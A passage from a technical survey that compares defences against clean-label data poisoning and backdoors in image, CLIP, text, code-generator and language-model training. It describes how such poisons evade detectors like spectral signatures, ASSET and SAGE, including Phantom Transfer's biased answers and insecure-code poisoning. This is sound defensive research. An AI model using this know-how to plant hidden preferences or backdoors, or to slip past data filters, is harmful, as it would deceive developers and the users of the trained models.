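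Pooling the classes also makes the poisons rarer. CTRL's 500 poisons are 10% of their class but 1% of the dataset, which raises the distance required by Tran and colleagues' lemma from 7.7 to 24.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation probably grows too, because the pooled images are more varied. Correct labels would have helped the detector here by letting it test the bird images separately.

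Other researchers have designed defences for unlabelled data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) names PatchSearch, which removes poisoned samples before self-supervised training. The paper also notes that most studies measure these attacks on a labelled task after training, so little is known about models that only sort images into groups.

### Captions in place of labels

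CLIP trains a model on images and captions together, giving matching pairs similar representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked it in two ways with the same patch, using 2.3 million image-caption pairs. In the dirty-label version, they changed the captions of patched images to phrases such as "a photo of a banana". In the clean-label version, they patched only images whose captions already mentioned a banana. The table gives AUROC for a standard image network.

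| Detector | Wrong captions | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Isolation forest | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Local outlier factor | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, which should be very small if a trigger controls that output. It ranked poisoned images almost perfectly when their captions had been changed, but did no better than chance when the captions were correct. Huang, Erfani and colleagues suggest that this is because the changed captions all follow a template, so the word "banana" acts like a class label, while the original captions vary and may give the method a less consistent output to preserve.

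The two versions also differ in poison rate, 0.01% with wrong captions and 0.07% with correct ones, but this probably does not explain the drop, because Cognitive Distillation scored at least 0.97 on five other triggers with wrong captions at a rate of 0.1%. The drop is therefore one of the clearer cases in which correct text seems to defeat a detector.

The last two rows are general methods for finding outliers, and their scores fell only slightly. The local outlier factor compares an image's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. When poisoned images are rare, the neighbours of one in a random batch are nearly all clean images and far from it. On a second type of network, no detector scored above 0.71 against the clean-label version, but the attack worked on only 19% of triggered images.

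Huang, Erfani and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to examine a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The training data contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about a cake. Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern from the trained model that worked as a trigger on 92% of test images. The search was easier than usual because they already suspected this caption, but the result shows that Neural Cleanse can recover a strong trigger that a model learned without any deliberately false caption. They did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering.

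### Text and program code

Text classifiers have class labels, but an attacker who rewrites a text can accidentally change its meaning and make the label wrong. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) tested this with film reviews. Seven readers judged whether samples from several supposedly clean-label attacks were positive or negative. Their majority judgment matched the label for 93% of unaltered reviews, but for only 18% of the reviews paraphrased by one attack. The samples were small, about 20 reviews per attack, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

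The table compares these verdicts with attack success before and after two defences, when 5% of the training data is poisoned. CUBE, like activation clustering, filters the training data by clustering representations.

| Trigger | Labels that match | No defence | STRIP | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 69% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Paraphrased sentence structure | 18% | 81% | 83% | 22% |
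| Biblical style | 87% | 99.6% | 96% | 6% |
| Slightly old-fashioned wording | 93% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 44% |

STRIP hardly affected any of the four attacks, including the one whose labels were mostly wrong, so correct labels cannot be the main reason for its failure. Label correctness does not explain CUBE's results either. CUBE had no effect on the inserted-sentence attack, although nearly a third of those labels were wrong, and it completely stopped an additional attack that imitated tweets, whose sampled labels were all correct. On news articles, it cut the success rate of the old-fashioned wording attack from 99% to 10%. Clustering can therefore work well on clean-label text, at least for some triggers.

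Code generators learn from descriptions paired with programs, without class labels. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure programs with insecure ones that do the same job and changed almost nothing else. Each poisoned program is still a correct response to its description, and there is no trigger. Improta fine-tuned three small models on 1,200 examples, of which 60 to 240 were poisoned.

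When 240 poisons made up 20% of the data, the spectral signatures method did best on the CodeT5+ model. It flagged about 120 examples, and half of them were poisons, so it found a quarter of all the poisons. If examples had been flagged at random, about 20% of them would have been poisons. On the other two models, the share was 25%, which is close to chance, and 3%, which is well below it.

Activation clustering was no more reliable. Improta scored it with F1, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The method's best score was 0.40, with 20% of the data poisoned, while flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On data with no poisons, one version of the method flagged 61% of the examples.

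Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, was the best of the three methods. It found 62% of the 240 poisons, and 80% of what it flagged was poisoned. With only 60 poisons, it found a similar share, but 70% of its flags were false alarms. Semgrep inspects the response itself, as a person checking labels would, and does not depend on the poisons being unusual in a model's representations.

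Improta attributes the failures of the other two methods to the missing trigger, but the study did not test a triggered attack for comparison. It also measured the quality of the generated code but not how often the models wrote insecure programs, so the attack may have been weak. Spectral signatures has also performed poorly on code with triggers. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), deleting the 2% of examples with the highest scores removed only 1.6% of the poisons in one version of the attack, and the method seemed mainly to pick out near-duplicates. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poison rates.

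### Correct answers that carry a preference

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned responses that look like ordinary, correct answers. They instructed a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while writing short answers to everyday prompts. They removed the answers in which the preference was noticeable and fine-tuned four language models on the rest. They measured success by asking each model 50 questions about its favourite country, president and so on, and counting how often it named the target.

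The three defences worked on the data before training. The first looked for unusually frequent words, and the second had a language model judge each answer. Both came in a basic form, for a defender who suspects poisoning but knows no details, and an informed form, for a defender who knows the target and exactly how the attack works. The third had another model paraphrase every answer. The table gives average success over four targets and four models.

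| Treatment of the data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, informed | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

Models trained on clean answers named the target less than 1% of the time. No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisons, about the same rate as for clean answers. Both filters can detect poisons, since in their basic forms they caught every one in a dataset with an inserted trigger word.

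The informed judge had little evidence to use. One answer that it removed from the pro-British data named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*, which is correct and would belong in any clean dataset. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on known examples from all four attacks, which no real defender would have. It correctly identified an answer's source (clean or one of the four targets) 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so individual answers contain some evidence, but it is weak. Filtering with this classifier stopped the attack for one target and left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three.

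The study also tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE on one of the four models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 46% to 76% of the time, depending on the target. It succeeded 36% to 78% of the time after spectral signatures was applied, 30% to 64% after activation clustering and 36% to 82% after SPECTRE.

We can learn almost nothing about the effect of correct labels from these failures, because every example in the main datasets was a poison. All three detectors look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, so with no clean examples, only poisons remained whatever the detectors deleted. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a separate, general-purpose sentence model, whereas the original methods rely on a network trained on the poisons.

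In a backdoor version of the attack, half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and the trained models expressed the preference mainly when a prompt mentioned a particular subject. The clean examples would have made this version a fairer test of the three older detectors, but the study reports no results for them on it. The informed judge and paraphrasing both failed to stop it. Questioning the finished model was more promising for the ordinary attack, where it raised suspicion in every test of a pro-Reagan model, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned one. It worked much less well on the backdoored models, which seldom reveal the preference unless the questioner happens to mention the right subject.

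## Tests of detectors that do not need a wrong label

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and STRIP depend on ordinary training to make the poisons stand out. Newer methods look for other signs, or change the training so that poisons behave differently from clean examples. If a wrong label helps detectors mainly through its effect on the network, these methods should find correctly labelled poisons nearly as well as mislabelled ones. Some of them do, but SIG and Narcissus poisons are still hard to detect.

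### Comparing an image with denoised copies

UltraClean, the filter that Zhao and Lao proposed, needs no trusted set. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Make two smoothed copies of every training image. In one, replace each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. In the other, replace it with the median of the pixels around it.
3. Run the image and its copies through the network and record the class probabilities, *v* for the image and *v₁* and *v₂* for the copies.
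4. Add up the absolute differences: *s* = ‖*v* − *v₁*‖₁ + ‖*v* − *v₂*‖₁.
5. Delete a chosen share of the dataset with the highest scores and retrain.

Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 98% for an ordinary bird image, and 97% and 96% for its two smoothed copies. The score is then 0.06. If smoothing a poison lowers the probability from 98% to 60% and 50%, the score is 1.72. Smoothing does not have to erase the trigger to raise the score. When Zhao and Lao trained networks directly on smoothed BadNets images, the attack still worked about 90% of the time. They argue that the small differences between a poison and its copies grow as they pass through the network's layers.

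Correct labels could weaken this signal. If smoothing damages the trigger on a truck labelled "bird", the network's output may change from "bird" to "truck", but the network can still recognise a real bird when the trigger is damaged. Label-consistent poisons have less of this protection than SIG poisons, because the label-consistent attack makes the bird itself hard to recognise, while SIG leaves the content alone.

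The results fit this reasoning. When Zhao and Lao deleted 30% of the whole dataset, they found 94% to 99.8% of the poisons in four dirty-label attacks and 97% in the label-consistent attack. For SIG on traffic signs, the same allowance found only 40%:

| Share of data deleted | SIG poisons found | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.5% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 40.1% | 96.5% |
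| 20% | 25.0% | 10.7% | 93.4% |
| 30% | 39.9% | 1.9% | 88.5% |

Random deletion would have removed about 10%, 20% and 30% of the poisons, so the filter hardly distinguished them from clean images. The attack still collapsed, even though about 89 of its 148 poisons remained in the data. The loss of so many training images may explain part of this effect, since clean accuracy also fell by seven percentage points.

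UltraClean did much better on hidden-trigger poisons, which contain faint, finely detailed alterations. In ten pairs of ImageNet classes, it found 72% to 100% of the poisons, while spectral signatures mostly found none. The attack success rate fell below 5% in nine pairs and to 27.5% in the other. Zhao and Lao specified which class the filter should search in this test, and they do not report how many clean images it deleted.

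They then searched all of ImageNet for 400 such poisons. Deleting 1% of the data removed 57% of the poisons and cut the attack success rate from 48% to 9%. Deleting 4% removed 84% of them (334 poisons) and stopped the attack with no loss of accuracy, but it meant discarding more than 40,000 images.

The defender still has to choose how much data to delete. An attacker can also make the alterations fainter. When Zhao and Lao did this with seven versions of the label-consistent attack, the filter's detection rate ranged from 71% to 89%, and the attack still worked on 22% to 48% of triggered images after retraining. They describe the filter's performance as consistently superior, but it is only a partial defence against an attack that needs few poisoned images.

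### Labels that look wrong to the network

Deep k-NN, a defence against triggerless poisoning, compares an example's label with the labels of its neighbours. As *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the defender finds the *k* training examples whose representations are nearest to the example's, and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them.

Comparing labels can reveal correctly labelled poisons because the comparison takes place in representation space. A frog image that the attacker has altered to resemble an airplane lies among airplane images there, so its label differs from those of its neighbours.

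The number of neighbours, *k*, has to be large. Suppose 500 altered frogs lie close together among 5,000 airplanes. If *k* is 50, the nearest neighbours of each altered frog may all be other altered frogs, and the majority label will then be "frog", the same as its own. If *k* is 5,000, most of the neighbours are airplanes. Han and colleagues set *k* to the number of examples per class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

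They tested Deep k-NN on three triggerless attacks, each with 500 poisons. Feature collision, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, pushes each poison onto the victim image in representation space. Bullseye polytope surrounds the victim image with poisons instead. Gradient matching imitates the effect of a wrong label on the network's weights, as Sleeper Agent does. The table gives the average number of poisons Deep k-NN found over 20 poisoned datasets, for three limits on how far the attacker could change a colour value.

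| Attack | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34 | 85 | 115 |
| Bullseye polytope | 65 | 176 | 219 |
| Gradient matching | 19 | 39 | 56 |

Larger changes let an attacker push a frog's representation further towards the airplanes, so we would expect the rise from left to right if Deep k-NN detects labels that conflict with a network's representation of the image. Gradient matching gives Deep k-NN the weakest signal, because it does not require the poison's representation to lie near the victim's. In every test, Deep k-NN also flagged about 187 clean images, or 0.4% of the data.

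The detector missed more than half of the poisons even in its best case, yet the attacks mostly failed after it removed the ones it caught. With the smallest limit, removing 65 of the bullseye poisons cut the attack's success from 20 victims in 20 to four in 20. The poisons nearest the victim image may account for most of the attack's effect, and they are also the most likely to have neighbours with a different label.

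The number of victims also fell for gradient matching, from 15 in 20 to two, but this drop is harder to credit to the detector. It removed only about 205 images, 19 of them poisons, yet accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95% to 90%. Deleting so little data should not lower accuracy that much, so the training of the defended networks may have differed in some other way.

If this account is right, Deep k-NN should miss SIG and Narcissus, because the network still gives their poisoned images bird-like features. Han and colleagues did not run the method on backdoor attacks, so this prediction remains untested.

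### Training that separates poisons from trusted data

Confusion training and ASSET use trusted images to find out which training examples ordinary content cannot explain. Qi and colleagues designed confusion training to destroy a network's ability to recognise ordinary images while leaving the backdoor intact:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Take one batch of suspect images with their given labels, and one batch of trusted images with random wrong labels.
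3. Adjust the network to fit both batches, giving the trusted batch more weight: loss = [ℓ(suspect) + (*λ* − 1)ℓ(trusted, wrong labels)] / *λ*, with *λ* greater than 2.
4. Repeat many times, with new wrong labels for the trusted images at each step so that the network cannot memorise them.
5. Discard the suspect examples with the highest loss and repeat the process on the rest, so that poisons make up a growing share.
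6. In classes that seem to contain poisons, flag every example whose label the network still predicts.

After this treatment, the network has been trained on pictures of real birds labelled as ships, horses and trucks, so it can no longer reliably predict "bird" from the bird itself. If it still predicts "bird" for a picture with a patch in the corner, the patch is probably the reason, whether the rest of the picture shows a truck or a bird.

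Qi and colleagues' own tests support this. In all three runs of each attack, confusion training found every poisoned image in the label-consistent and SIG attacks on CIFAR-10 and the SIG attack on traffic signs. It wrongly flagged 0.3% to 0.7% of the clean images. After retraining, none of these attacks worked on more than 1% of images with the trigger.

Those tests used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method still found every poison in both CIFAR-10 attacks, but false positives rose to 13.7% for the label-consistent attack, 2.0% for SIG, and 21% for one of the evasive dirty-label attacks. A smaller trusted set represents ordinary birds less well, so the network keeps fitting more of the clean ones. The method also gave unstable results and often failed with two of the four network designs that Qi and colleagues tried, which they attribute to those designs being harder to train.

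The method assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ordinary features of the class. This assumption fails for Narcissus because its trigger depends on those features, so the mislabelled birds in the trusted batch weaken the trigger too. Qi and colleagues identified this kind of dependence as a way to attack their method, but did not test Narcissus.

Confusion training found none of the 25 Narcissus poisons in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. But when Han and colleagues planted 500, confusion training cut the attack success rate from 91% to 10%, though clean accuracy also fell from 95% to 91%. Entanglement with the target class therefore doesn't always defeat the method. The number of poisons probably matters too, although the two groups' tests also differed in other ways.

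Han and colleagues also tested confusion training on three clean-label attacks that put an ordinary trigger on images selected for being hard to classify, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Afterwards, the attacks still succeeded 81% of the time with a BadNets patch, 57% with a blended trigger and 76% with SIG. None of these triggers consists of target-class features, so entanglement cannot explain the failures. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, reported perfect detection of SIG when the images were chosen at random.

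ASSET, by Pan and colleagues, also combines trusted and suspect images but pushes the network in opposite directions on the two. It trains a separate detector network, using the variance of the network's raw class scores *f₁* to *fₖ* around their mean *f̄*:

*L* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²

Each round lowers *L* on a batch of trusted images, which flattens the scores, and then raises it on a batch of suspect images. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, because clean images appear in both batches. Poisons appear only among the suspect images, so their loss stays high. If the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead of *L* in the second step because it works faster, but the method does not need labels.

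This simple version fails when poisons are rare. With 25 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch of 200 has about a one-in-ten chance of including a poison, so the second step mostly raises the loss of clean images. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step. They run both batches through a network trained on the poisoned data, then train a small classifier on its outputs to give trusted images a 0 and suspect images a 1. Because both batches contain clean images, training again pushes their scores in both directions, and the suspect images that score closest to 1 are the most likely to be poisons. The outer step raises the loss only on those images.

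To set the final cut-off, ASSET ignores the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the other half and flags the examples that would be extremely unlikely under it. The defender has to assume that poisons make up no more than half of the data, but does not have to guess their number.

ASSET found 23 of the 25 Narcissus poisons (92%) and wrongly flagged about 170 clean images (0.34%). Removing the flagged images did not harm accuracy, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. In the main comparison, it found on average 96% of the poisons in four dirty-label attacks and 95% in three clean-label attacks. During fine-tuning, it found 95% of the Sleeper Agent poisons and 96% of the hidden-trigger poisons.

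Correct labels seem to make almost no difference to ASSET, but Pan and colleagues tested it under nearly ideal conditions. They drew the 1,000 trusted images from the same benchmark's test set, so the two opposing steps could cancel out on clean images. If a defender's trusted photographs came from a different camera or website, some clean training images might look unfamiliar and keep a high loss.

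### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

A defender who has only the finished network cannot use any of these methods. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* proposes an addition to existing tests of finished networks, including Neural Cleanse. Both its ordinary features and the trigger can raise the target class's score on such a test, while only ordinary features can raise the scores of other classes. If the detector cannot use the ordinary features, the target class should stand out more.

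The defender needs about ten clean images of each class. For each class, an optimiser finds a mask that keeps the internal features the network needs to recognise that class. The detector then runs its usual search, but penalises inputs whose features resemble those the mask keeps.

The paper explains the idea with a linear classifier, which scores an input *y* for class *k* as *w*ₖ · *y*, where *w*ₖ is assumed to be a weighted sum of the training examples labelled *k*. The detector looks for the highest score among inputs of length 1 that are at right angles to every clean example of the class. For an unpoisoned class, this score is zero, because *w*ₖ is a sum of clean examples only. For the target class, *w*ₖ also includes a poison *b*, and the highest score is the length of the part of *b* at right angles to all the clean examples.

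The argument assumes that *b* is an image from another class, so both the trigger and the foreign content remain. If *b* is instead a correctly labelled bird, its bird content mostly disappears along with that of the other birds, leaving the trigger. The remaining signal is weaker but not zero, unless the trigger lies in directions that bird images already occupy, and Narcissus comes closest to that case.

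The best results came from adding the penalty to MMBD, a detector that searches for the input on which the network scores one class furthest above all the others. The table shows how often it detected the backdoor and identified the right target class, over five runs on each of ten CIFAR-10 networks. Refool is a clean-label attack that uses reflections, like those in a window, as its trigger.

| Attack | Labels | MMBD alone | With the penalty |
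|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 82% | 92% |
| SIG | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Refool | Correct | 76% | 94% |
| Label-consistent, 5% of dataset | Correct | 30% | 76% |
| Label-consistent, 10% of dataset | Correct | 78% | 100% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 16% | 56% |

With the penalty, MMBD raised false alarms in only 4% of runs on clean networks. Narcissus was the hardest of these attacks to detect, which is consistent with the linear argument, but MMBD still detected it in more than half of the runs. SIG was easy to detect, probably because MMBD does not need the trigger to be small.

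Another experiment put a dog's face on images of other classes and labelled them "dog", so the trigger was made of target-class features but the labels were wrong. MMBD with the penalty detected this backdoor in at least 90% of runs, even when the face was most visible. Sharing features with the target class is therefore not enough to hide a trigger from this method, although a cropped face differs from the Narcissus pattern in many ways besides its labels.

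The penalty helped Neural Cleanse less, raising its result on the label-consistent attack from 0% to 4%, even though Qi and colleagues had successfully used Neural Cleanse to remove that kind of backdoor. The backdoors in this test were weaker, working on 88.5% of triggered images rather than 99.8%, and the researchers made the attack differently. The conflicting results mean that a correctly labelled patch can sometimes escape Neural Cleanse.

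The paper also tests its mixed-label attack, in which some triggered images keep their correct labels. With 50 mislabelled BadNets images, MMBD with the penalty detected the backdoor in 96% of runs. Adding 50 correctly labelled images lowered the detection rate to 70%, and adding 150 lowered it to 46%, while the attack success rate stayed close to 90%.

The correctly labelled images hid the backdoor because training on them made the network ignore the trigger outside the source class, as in the evasive attacks that Qi and colleagues tested. The decline is therefore weak evidence about attacks like SIG.

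### Starting from known poisons

Most of these methods learn what clean data looks like and treat departures from it as suspicious. Han and colleagues' detector, SAGE, also uses a few confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10, its default is two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares every suspect image *i* with every verified image *j* and computes

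*ĝᵢ* = Σⱼ exp(*τ* · simᵢⱼ) *gⱼ* / Σⱼ exp(*τ* · simᵢⱼ)

where simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of their representations, *gⱼ* is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and *τ* controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the image if *ĝᵢ* is at least 0.5. The two poisons have to outweigh 20 clean images, so a suspect image must be a good deal more similar to them than to most of the others. The training labels of the suspect images play no part in the calculation.

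On the three triggerless attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. After retraining, at most one victim in 20 was still misclassified. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but the attack's success still fell from six victims in 20 to two.

Backdoor attacks were also harder for SAGE to stop. With 500 poisons, SAGE cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%. The three attacks that used hard-to-classify images started at 90% or more, and SAGE reduced them to 27% for the BadNets patch, 34% for SIG and 46% for the blended trigger. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. Han and colleagues do not report how many backdoor poisons SAGE found, so the remaining success could come from its missing a few very effective poisons or from its missing many.

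The choice of verified clean images mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 clean images in one set of tests when the verified images covered every class equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew them at random, because clean images from a class with no verified examples could end up closest to a poisoned image.

The method assumes that a few poisons resemble the rest. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues did not test this. Someone also has to find the first two poisons. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisons, an inspector who recognised every poison would examine about 200 randomly chosen images on average to find two. With 25 poisons, as in the Narcissus test by Pan and colleagues, it would take about 4,000.

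### Where the trusted data comes from

The most direct evidence that real inspectors miss poisons comes from the 2023 study that introduced Meta-Sift, a method for picking a clean subset out of a poisoned dataset. According to Han and colleagues' summary, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered content and correct labels, which was close to chance. At that rate, an inspector would have to check more than 1,400 images to find two of 500 poisons, compared with 200 for an inspector who missed none.

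Defenders who need only clean images have the same problem. If people cannot recognise clean-label poisons, they cannot confirm that an image is free of them. The Meta-Sift study also tested five automatic ways to select clean CIFAR-10 images. None of them was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

The risk depends on how much trusted data a method needs. The table shows the expected number of poisons in that data if a defender draws it at random from a CIFAR-10 training set without inspecting it, and all the poisons are in one class.

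| Method | Trusted clean images | Expected poisons, 500 in dataset | Expected poisons, 25 in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| ASSET | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Class subspace orthogonalization | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| SAGE | 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

In the Meta-Sift study, the performance of five defences that rely on trusted data collapsed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. One of them did worse than random guessing with a single poison among 100 images.

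Poisons in the trusted set could weaken each of the methods above. In ASSET, the first step would lower the loss on these poisons and cancel the rise that is supposed to expose the others. In confusion training, a trusted bird image with the trigger would get random wrong labels, which would teach the network that the trigger does not predict "bird". SAGE would treat a poison as an example of clean data, and other poisons would match it closely. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

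When the researchers gave 30% of the trusted images wrong labels, class subspace orthogonalization's detection of BadNets fell only from 96% to 90%, and its detection of the mixed-label attack from 70% to 66%. But a mislabelled clean image does not contain the trigger, so this does not show that the method would work with a poisoned trusted set.

Defenders can avoid the problem by collecting trusted images themselves instead of selecting them from the suspect data. Qi and colleagues suggest taking new photographs, for example. These images may differ from the training data in lighting, sharpness or subject. Class subspace orthogonalization worked about as well when its trusted images had altered colours or added blur, but it uses them only to identify the main features of each class. ASSET depends much more on a close match, and Pan and colleagues' main tests did not include such a mismatch.

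UltraClean and Deep k-NN avoid the problem because neither needs a trusted set. They are also the two methods here that there is the clearest reason to expect will miss SIG.
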